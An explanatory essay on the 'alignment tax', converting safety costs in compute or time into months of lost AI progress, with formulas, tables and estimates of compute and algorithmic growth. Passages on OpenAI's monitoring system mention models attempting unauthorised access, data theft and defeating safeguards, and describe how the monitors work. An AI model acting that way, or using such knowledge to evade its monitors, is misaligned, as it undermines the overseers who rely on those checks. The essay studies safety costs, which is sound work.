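# How an alignment tax turns into lost months of AI progress

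## What an alignment tax is and why it is counted in months

An alignment tax, which some writers call a safety tax, is the extra cost of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe, compared with building it without that care. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users want from it. The extra cost may be computing power, lost performance or time. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since nobody collects it and much of it is not financial. The wiki also describes two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning its system and has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between.

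The size of the tax matters because developers can refuse to take it on. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Systems of that level could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because so many developers would gain from going further.

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is merely competent. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises the two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, through persuasion or coordination among them. The other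 is to reduce it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align.

Usage has varied since. Wiktionary defines the tax only as a loss of capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a machine-learning paper, counts both the difficulty of implementing a safety technique and how much the technique reduces general capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, describes the tax as a "computational and temporal burden" on development. The wider sense is the right one for a race, because a developer that needs more compute or more weeks falls behind even if its finished model scores as well as its rivals' models.

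Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated the costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is what the aligned model loses on some capability against an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, compute, pay for the people who rate its answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one fresh from its main training run) into a sufficiently aligned one.

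OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 further, on human feedback, to follow instructions. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, with data and code to reuse, they took about three months to produce a pretty good model. Leike did not expect that saving to carry over to much stronger models, because he thought the existing techniques would at some point stop working on them.

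*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already described the same costs by comparing a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives before them or not much later.

### Yudkowsky's 50% or two years

Yudkowsky expressed the tax in time two years before Christiano's talk. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), a page on the wiki Arbital, he compared two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better. The two projects have the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar compute. A responsible team hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while a reckless team cuts every possible corner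 and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project will, in the ordinary case, need at least 50% more serial time than the reckless one, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, so extra staff or machines do not shorten it.

Suppose the reckless project takes six years. Half of that is three years, which exceeds the two-year limit, so the careful project needs at least eight years in all. Now take a developer that brings out a new model every six months. Half of six months is three, well under the limit, and the careful version takes nine months. The two branches of the rule meet at a project of four years. (Yudkowsky had a single project ending in AGI in mind, so the six-month case stretches his claim to something he was not discussing.)

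He argued mainly by analogy. He listed demands that usually add at least half again to development time, including safety of any kind, reliable behaviour in situations that engineers cannot test beforehand, and avoiding even one catastrophic failure. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs an extraordinary amount of advance checking. NASA produced nearly bug-free code for some projects at, by his figure, a hundred times the usual cost per line. The OpenBSD project, which set out to write a secure operating system, had to keep its code more minimal than that of larger Linux systems, and he guessed that approving each element added far more than 50%. He attributed the added time to extra modules, properties that must hold everywhere in the system, longer chains of approval, deeper tests, and occasionally having to reject a fast solution.

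Engineers who do not fully understand a system also cannot know which part will nearly fail, so they have to reinforce all of it. Before the Challenger disaster, the Space Shuttle's engineers could not have saved effort by reinforcing only the O-rings, the seals that failed. On this view, an AGI team would likewise spend time on many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky doubted that any experienced software manager would believe that a safe and robust version of a partly superhuman intelligence takes only 1.5 times as long to build as one with every corner cut.

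These analogies are weak evidence for a specific number. Yudkowsky chose them himself and timed none of them. The OpenBSD figure is qualified with "probably", and the NASA figure measures money per line of code, which could rise a hundredfold without development time rising nearly as much. Nobody built a careful and a careless version of the same space probe to compare how long each took. The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. One failure can be ruinous for a space probe or in an operating room, and sceptics dispute, among other things, whether AI systems belong in that category. Yudkowsky openly addressed the page to people who already accepted that high intelligence can go with almost any goal (the "orthogonality thesis") but still thought alignment would take little extra time. For those readers, the analogies make a positive tax likely, but they don't show that it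 is 50% rather than 20% or 300%. Yudkowsky offered his figure as a minimum.

The nine months and three months in Leike's account of his experience at OpenAI overstate how much time care alone added. People who compared answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because GPT-3 had not been trained to help them. A reckless rival that wanted customers would have had to do much of the same training, and work that the rival also does is not part of the tax, even if it is alignment work.

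In *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* (July 2017), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed ways that safety work might delay a team. He imagined a company that could have its system improving itself without limit within a year if it did not care about the consequences. In one entry, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks along dangerous lines, but finds that no program can classify the system's thoughts. In another, the team tries to forbid reasoning about some subject, and the ban cripples everything else. Several entries end in a redesign that takes "many months of effort". Soares warned that the list was one person's output on one day. He compared the tax with a team's lead over its competitors, and concluded that a careful group should hope to approach AGI more than a year ahead of everyone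 else.

### Why a percentage is not enough

Yudkowsky's rule adds two years to a careful six-year project and three months to a careful six-month project. The six-month project grows by a larger fraction, half rather than a third, but a rival one year behind would overtake only the six-year project. A developer's *lead* is how far ahead of the next developer it is before any alignment tax. The *lag* is the time a taxed developer needs to reach the level that an untaxed one has now. A developer with a five-month lead and a three-month lag is still two months ahead.

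A developer that is far enough ahead can slow down on its own and spend the time on safety without falling behind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and notes that "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you". If every developer races to gain a lead it can spend later, none may gain much of one. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they make available. One relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years, another relies on the US government securing one to three years, and a third relies on a leading company using its own lead of two to nine months. A tax of three months would fit into most of that last range, but a tax of two years would not, whatever its size as a percentage.

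Counting the tax in months assumes that arriving first is what matters, which makes months a natural unit for the race between frontier developers but a poor one for a settled market. Kokotajlo described scenarios where this assumption holds and where it doesn't. In one, a single system improves so fast past some threshold that its owner gains control over everyone else. A project that arrives 100 days later loses, even if its AI is twice as capable and half the price. In another, AI systems gradually take over the economy across decades, and cost and quality matter far more than the date. Leike similarly thought that a 10% tax might ruin a company selling to customers, while a tenfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research.

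Another problem with a fixed percentage is that it suggests developers devote the same fraction of their resources to alignment forever, whereas people who talk about "solving" alignment imagine a large effort that ends. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* addresses this by letting the tax vary with the technology's capability, so that both pictures become special cases. A percentage then means little without a capability level.

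Converting an alignment tax measured in compute into months requires knowing how fast compute grows. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, now prefers the term *software progress*, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date to get *effective compute*. A developer that trains with three times last year's compute, using methods that need a third as much for the same result, has nine times last year's effective compute. Epoch points out that this is a simplification,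 because it treats a new method as equally helpful at every scale, and some methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

If a developer gives up half its effective compute while the industry's effective compute quadruples each year, it is left with what an untaxed rival had six months ago. If the industry's effective compute only doubles each year, the lag is a full year.

When an alignment tax lowers a model's performance, the size of the loss is hard to express as a percentage. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* observes, someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. Indices built from many tests have the same problem. The best known, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, with more credit for doing well on the harder ones.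 Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If safety work had lowered that score by five points, to 161, describing the loss as 3% would be close to meaningless. It would be more useful to find the date when the best model anywhere first reached 161, because the months between that date and Astra's release can be compared directly with how many months behind a rival is.

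A second measure comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Hours are easy to picture, but here they measure task length rather than calendar time. A model with half its rival's horizon is behind by however long the frontier horizon took to double.

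## How a share of compute converts into months

Suppose two developers own the same machines and use the same methods, and one of them moves a fixed share of its compute to safety work. Call that *tax share* s. The developer keeps 1 − s for making its models more capable, so a tax share of 10% leaves it 90%. Suppose also that both developers multiply their effective compute by the same *growth factor*, G, every year. These two numbers are enough to work out the lag:

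1. Set the untaxed developer's effective compute today at 1. The taxed developer has 1 − s.
2. The taxed developer's compute also grows by a factor of G each year, because a constant share of a growing budget grows as fast as the budget. After t years it has (1 − s) × G^t.
3. It reaches its rival's present level when (1 − s) × G^t = 1, which means G^t = 1/(1 − s).
4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G. Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any other base gives the same ratio.
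5. Multiplying by 12 turns years into months.

**Lag in months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln G**

For a tax of one half and fourfold growth, this gives six months, as before. By the time the taxed developer reaches its rival's present level of compute, the rival has had another six months of growth, so the gap in months stays the same while the gap in absolute compute widens.

The table gives the lag in months for five tax shares and three yearly growth factors. The factor of four is about how much OpenAI's computing power grew in each of 2024 and 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The factor of five is how much training compute for frontier language models has grown each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The factor of fifteen combines that fivefold growth with a threefold yearly gain from better software.

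| Tax share (s) | G = 4 | G = 5 | G = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 19.9 | 17.2 | 10.2 |

For small s, ln(1/(1 − s)) is nearly equal to s, so each percentage point of tax delays progress by about 2.3 days at G = 5 and 1.3 days at G = 15. This approximation works well up to about 10%. At G = 5, it gives 23 days for a 10% tax, where the exact figure is 24, and 113 days for a 50% tax, where the exact figure is 157.

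Each halving of the compute left for capability adds the same lag, which is the time compute takes to double. At G = 5 that is 5.2 months, so a developer that gives up half its compute is 5.2 months behind, one that gives up three quarters is 10.3 months behind, and one that gives up seven eighths is 15.5 months behind. Each additional percentage point of tax adds more lag than the one before. Going from no tax to 10% adds 24 days, while going from 80% to 90% halves the remaining compute and adds 5.2 months. At 99% the lag is almost three years, and it grows without limit as s approaches 100%.

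Faster growth shortens the lag because the tax removes the same fraction of compute at any growth rate, and a faster-growing developer makes up that fraction sooner. But each month of lag also matters more, since a rival one month ahead has 14% more effective compute at G = 5 and 25% more at G = 15.

A developer could also keep the model the same size and train for longer, but this would only postpone part of the lag. Suppose a run takes 90 days and the developer has 10% fewer machines. The same run now takes 100 days, so the model comes out ten days late instead of 24. The next run starts ten days late. The developer's fleet has grown a little in those ten days, so this run loses less time, but it still finishes about 16 days behind the rival's. The third finishes 19 days behind. The delay approaches 24 days, because the taxed fleet takes that long to grow to the size its rival's fleet had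 at the same stage.

### Shares and overheads

Developers often state a safety cost as extra compute on top of a job, rather than as a share of a budget. An *overhead* of o means that a job which used to cost 1 now costs 1 + o. A fixed budget then buys only 1/(1 + o) as much work. Setting this equal to 1 − s gives s = o/(1 + o), and the lag becomes:

**Lag in months = 12 × ln(1 + o) / ln G**

If a developer with 100 units of compute moves 50% of them to safety, it has 50 left to train a model. If it instead keeps all 100 for training but safety measures double the compute that training requires, an overhead of 100%, it can again train only a 50-unit model. The tax is the same in both cases, and the developer loses 5.2 months of progress at G = 5.

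Confusing a share with an overhead does little harm when the numbers are small. At G = 5, a 20% share delays progress by 1.7 months, and a 20% overhead, which is a 16.7% share, delays it by 1.4. At 90%, the delay is 17.2 months for a share and 4.8 for an overhead. The tenfold tax that Leike thought tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research is a 900% overhead, which is the same as a 90% share.

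Leike's guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost is also an overhead. At G = 5, it converts to a delay of 11 to 41 days. These figures are upper limits for those percentages, because the calculation counts the whole cost as compute and assumes a careless rival would have skipped all of the work.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives a more recent overhead, for a system that monitors its models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that the system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the compute used to run a model,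 as opposed to adjusting it. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is also inference, because the model has to run to make the attempts.

The 20% overhead applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's compute. Monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of the newer Astra with tools. If such inference made up a quarter of research compute, the overhead on research as a whole would be 5%, and the lag at G = 5 would be 11 days. If it made up a tenth, the lag would be four or five days. Even if all research compute were monitored inference, the lag would be 41 days. OpenAI does not publish the fraction, and it says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*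 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it would not bill customers for the overhead, so it has to supply the extra compute itself.

Taxes are easier to combine in months than in percentages, because lags add. A developer that moves 10% of its compute to safety and has a 20% overhead on everything it does with the rest keeps 0.9/1.2, or 75%, of its useful compute, so the total tax is 25%, not 30%. Moving the compute sets the developer back 24 days and the overhead sets it back 41, for a total of 65. Lags also subtract. If the developer gives up 10% of its compute and a rival gives up 5%, the developer falls 24 − 12 = 12 days further behind the rival. The full 24-day lag applies only against a rival that gives up nothing.

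### A share of what?

If a company says it uses 10% of its compute for safety, it can mean at least three things: 10% of the final training run, of research compute or of total compute. The final training run produces the released model. Research compute also includes the experiments, trial runs and failures that come before it. Total compute also includes the machines that serve customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. That year, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. Research and development took a larger share in 2024. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and finds the same pattern at other labs.

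Consider, then, a developer with 100 units of compute that uses 50 for serving, 40 for experiments and 10 for its final training run. (The split between experiments and the final run is invented for illustration. Epoch's estimate implies only that final runs take less than half of research compute.) The developer moves five units to safety:

| Where the five units come from | Tax share | Lag at G = 5 |
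|---|---|---|
| All uses, in proportion | 5% | 12 days |
| Research only, in proportion | 10% | 24 days |
| The final run only | 50% | 5.2 months |

Taking the same five units can delay progress by anywhere from twelve days to five months, depending on where they come from. A sensible developer would not take them all from the final run, since experiments use four times as much compute and some of them matter less. Taking the units from serving would not directly delay the next model, but it would mean slower answers, tighter usage limits or lost sales, and in time less money to buy compute.

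The tax is usually best measured as a share of research compute, because the developer can shift machines between experiments and final runs. If the final run shrinks by the same share as the rest of research compute, the formula applies unchanged. If the developer cuts only experiments, the next model loses no training compute, but the developer discovers better methods more slowly, which can widen the gap over time.

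The even split is uncertain. Epoch worked from reported figures rather than a full account by OpenAI. In February 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". That would put research above half, but it combines compute with other investment. Chen was responding to current and former employees who had said the company was moving resources towards ChatGPT (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). A larger research budget would make a given share of all compute a smaller tax on research.

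An announced share may also differ from the share a team receives, and a pledge that a company doesn't honour doesn't slow its progress. OpenAI once pledged 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the pledge. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI turned down the team's requests for compute, and the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

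Such a pledge also needs to specify when the share is measured. By 20%, a company might mean a fifth of the machines it has on the day it makes the promise. If its fleet then quadruples every year, those machines are 5% of the fleet a year later and just over 1% the year after. At G = 4, the lag falls from almost two months to two weeks and then to three days.

### If OpenAI moved 5 to 10% of its compute

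OpenAI says it is increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post, OpenAI promises to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no percentage. A plausible example is a shift of 5 to 10% of compute from training new models to safety.

If the 5 to 10% is a share of research compute, the lag is between 7 days (5% at G = 15) and 24 days (10% at G = 5). The lag is the same if the 5 to 10% is a share of all compute and OpenAI cuts research and serving by the same percentage.

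If the alignment tax is a share of all compute but comes entirely out of research, then at 2025's even split the tax on research doubles to between 10 and 20%, and the lag is 14 to 51 days. If research takes 60% of compute, which would fit Chen's remark, the tax on research is 8 to 17% and the lag is 12 to 41 days.

The delay would be much longer only if "training new models" meant final training runs alone. In the example above, those runs use a fifth of research compute, so moving 5 to 10% of research compute out of them would cut their compute by 25 to 50%. At G = 5, the developer would fall two to five months behind. OpenAI would have little reason to do this while it could cut experiments instead, so a lag of one to seven weeks seems the better estimate for a shift of this size.

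### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on four assumptions: effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, effective compute determines capability, the tax starts once and stays constant, and developers can move compute freely between uses.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When growth slows, a lag calculated from past growth is shorter than the time a developer will need to reach its rival's current level. If a developer gives up half its compute just as growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, it has the compute its rival had 5.2 months ago, but it will need 9.1 months to reach what its rival has now.

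The second assumption matters most for the G = 15 column, which gives the taxed developer the same software gains as its rival even though it trains with less compute. Some of those gains may be smaller at lower compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study discussed by Epoch AI, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If all the yearly software gain came from running known methods at larger scale, a developer that cut its training compute would also lose part of that gain. It could recover the gain only by catching up to its rival's training compute, which grows fivefold a year rather than fifteenfold. The lag for a 50% tax would then be 5.2 months instead of 3.1.

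That is the extreme case, because a developer with less compute could still use better data, the other likely source of the gain. The study's experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch calls its extrapolation from there to 10^23 heroic. The true lag probably lies between the two columns, but the evidence doesn't show where.

The lag changes when the tax does. If a developer raises its tax from 5% to 10% and then to 20% of compute over three years, its lag at G = 5 rises from 12 days to 24 and then to 51. If safety work took a growing share every year, so that the share left for capability fell by the same factor each time, the developer's growth rate would be lower and the lag would increase indefinitely. The formula overstates the lag from a short restriction. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security around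 its most capable models in August 2026, and that the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. A permanent 59.2% tax on a company's best models would cause a lag of 6.7 months at G = 5, but a restriction lasting a few weeks would cause a much smaller one.

The same episode gives some evidence on how freely compute can move. As the Astra-class allocation fell, the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, and Constantin reports that this made up for about 85% of the drop. If each percentage is relative to that group's earlier allocation, Astra-class work had used about a quarter of these GPUs, and total use fell by around 2%. So most of the freed GPUs were back in use within weeks. But they were used for other models, and a GPU running an experiment on an older model doesn't replace one training the next flagship. OpenAI wrote that a "significant number of workloads"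 would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. It also wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. A tax share calculated from chips alone would miss most of that delay.

For a small, planned shift in compute, a proportional estimate may instead overstate the lost progress. The Irish Times reports that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and that the company has turned down or cut back many requests from people who do not work on language models. A company that ranks its projects this way can take a 5% alignment tax from the ones it values least and lose less than 5% of its progress.

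A developer could also buy more compute to replace what the tax uses. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If half of that goes to research, replacing 5 to 10% of the research compute would cost between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Developers can sometimes rent capacity, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX, but a new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Extra spending would not remove the tax, since a careless rival with the same money would use the new chips to improve capabilities.

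## Which growth rate to use

Published growth rates for AI range from 2.5-fold a year for chip sales to sixtyfold for one measure of algorithmic progress. The lag varies much less than these rates because its formula divides by the logarithm of the growth factor G. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by another 2 to 60, G is between 10 and 300, but the lag from giving up half of a compute budget only ranges from 3.6 months down to 1.5. Leaving algorithmic progress out of G gives a lag of 5.2 months.

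### Training compute

The fivefold yearly rate is for the top five language models since 2020, a period in which their training compute rose by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, so a developer that gives up half its compute falls 4.6 to 6.0 months behind. For notable models in general, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated a lower rate of 4.1 times a year, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses.

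Developers have scaled up by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, continuing to train is no longer worthwhile. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold, and the lag from a 50% tax would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

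An average since 2020 may also overstate recent growth. Epoch AI noted in its review of software progress that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they train their models with, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

### Algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated from 231 language models that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew about 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The data cover only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages.

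The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that they don't. Parker Whitfill pointed out that if the developers with the most compute have better or worse algorithms than the rest, the estimate will be too high or too low, and the true rate could be several times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. To isolate the effect of compute, it compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. On average, doubling the compute added 0.12 units to the score. Frontier models were gaining about 0.30 units a year more than their extra compute could explain. Matching that gain through compute alone would have required about a sixfold increase in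 compute each year.

The growth rate is very uncertain, with estimates across model families running from 1 to 50 times a year. The Llama 2 slope gives a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 slope gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

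These figures also let us check the lag without separate growth rates for compute and algorithms. The frontier score was rising by 0.55 units a year. Halving compute lowers the score by 0.12 units, which the frontier takes 2.5 months to gain. The lag is 3.0 months with the Llama 2 slope and 1.8 months with the Llama 3.1 slope. The disagreement between fourfold and twentyfold algorithmic progress therefore changes the lag by only about five weeks. The check assumes that doubling compute raises the score by the same amount at every scale.

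Ho, the first author of both papers, has since given ten times a year as his best guess for all training, including the later stages. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times, and he says he might give different numbers on another day.

### Leaders and followers

Matching an existing model is easier than building one better than any so far. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes between progress on these two tasks. *Catch-up progress* is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model first reaches it. *Frontier progress* is how fast better algorithms raise the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute.

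Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is reachable and may learn the methods that reached it. They can also train a smaller model on a larger one's output, a technique called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a follower match the larger model, but it does not let the developer of the best model surpass that model with the same compute.

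Scher set a series of thresholds on a benchmark index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each threshold, he tracked the smallest amount of training compute with which a model released between 2023 and 2025 had passed it, and fitted a line through those record-setting models. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A mean weighted towards the thresholds he trusted most was close to 60-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

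The results for single thresholds range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, which is a good reason not to trust any one of them. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass one threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch's estimate, but algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Following only the model trained with the least compute at each level also favours models whose compute was underestimated. One reader objected that newer models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks and often do more of their computation when answering, which training compute leaves out. Scher agreed that the first point was an important limitation but did not think the second was a major concern, because running a model on a task usually costs little. The same reader nevertheless predicted that the compute needed to match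 one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold over the next year, and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

A taxed leader should therefore use the rate of frontier progress, and a taxed follower should use the rate of catch-up progress to estimate when it will match an existing model. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve at Scher's twentyfold catch-up rate, a follower that gives up half its compute matches the model 1.8 months late. A leader that gives up half its compute reaches its next new capability 3.1 months late if algorithms improve threefold a year.

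A developer's growth rate changes with its position. A follower that wants to overtake has nobody ahead to learn from once it draws level. A leader whose tax lets a rival pass it becomes a follower, and can then recover at closer to the catch-up rate, as long as the rival has released its model. If the rival keeps the model to itself, or refuses access to competitors, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees, the former leader loses much of this advantage. The catch-up rate is also a poor guide for a developer that is only a few weeks behind, since Scher's data cover what the whole industry achieved over months.

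### Gains that appear only at scale

Multiplying the growth of compute by algorithmic progress assumes that the two are separate, which Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Both figures are far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch's 2024 paper estimated for 2012 to 2023.

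Much of the missing gain may come from running the same methods at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The advantage of both grows with compute. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to have improved its algorithms every year when compared with an LSTM.

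The growth rate therefore depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Compared with an LSTM, these models become 63% more efficient each year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

Estimating the effect of an alignment tax requires knowing how much algorithmic gain a developer loses along with its compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* provides a way to estimate this, using figures from an earlier version of the study. The extrapolated gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with actual compute growth, and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress came from the growth in compute.

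Suppose half of a threefold yearly efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, also depends on scale, while compute grows fivefold a year. Each fivefold increase in compute then brings a 1.73-fold gain in efficiency, because 1.73 × 1.73 = 3. Halving the compute undoes 0.43 of such a step (ln 2 / ln 5), which reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.73^0.43, or 1.27. The developer's effective compute therefore falls by a factor of 2 × 1.27 = 2.5 instead of 2. At G = 15, the lag is 4.1 months instead of 3.1, and for a 10% tax it is 19 days instead of 14. If all the gain depended on scale, the lags would be those for compute alone.

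Half is a rough guess, and the share that depends on scale could be higher or lower. Most of the gains that remained at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer, so the share would be higher without another discovery of that size. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, may also help more at larger scale, though Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold gain. On the other hand, Forethought cites work suggesting that filtering training data helps less as compute grows. It is still unclear how reinforcement learning behaves, and Forethought knows of no clean measurement.

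Patel and Han (2026) confirm in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that progress at small scale is slow. They paired each year's public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better designs reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 and better data by a factor of 12. With both, efficiency improved by only 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han list several reasons why this falls short of threefold, including that some improvements only help in bigger models. They also tested on fairly easy multiple-choice questions and did not study synthetic data.

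The lag formula should not use 1.57 for a frontier developer. A 10% tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP leaves a run of 9 × 10^25, where nearly everything that works at the frontier still works. The right rate depends on how quickly the gains shrink just below the frontier, which the small experiments cannot show directly.

Another kind of double counting can arise inside a company. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a developer that gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, problems with the connections between them lower the figure to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers could fairly call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who estimates compute growth from the number of chips, assuming a constant 60%, has already counted that gain as compute. The post's author suspects that this inflates the guess by Dario Amodei,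 Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year, but admits to having no experience training language models.

### Laboratories and the chip supply

A tax on research compute falls on a whole laboratory, so growth in the laboratory's total compute may be a better guide than growth in the largest training runs. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than its power supply, because newer chips do more work per watt.

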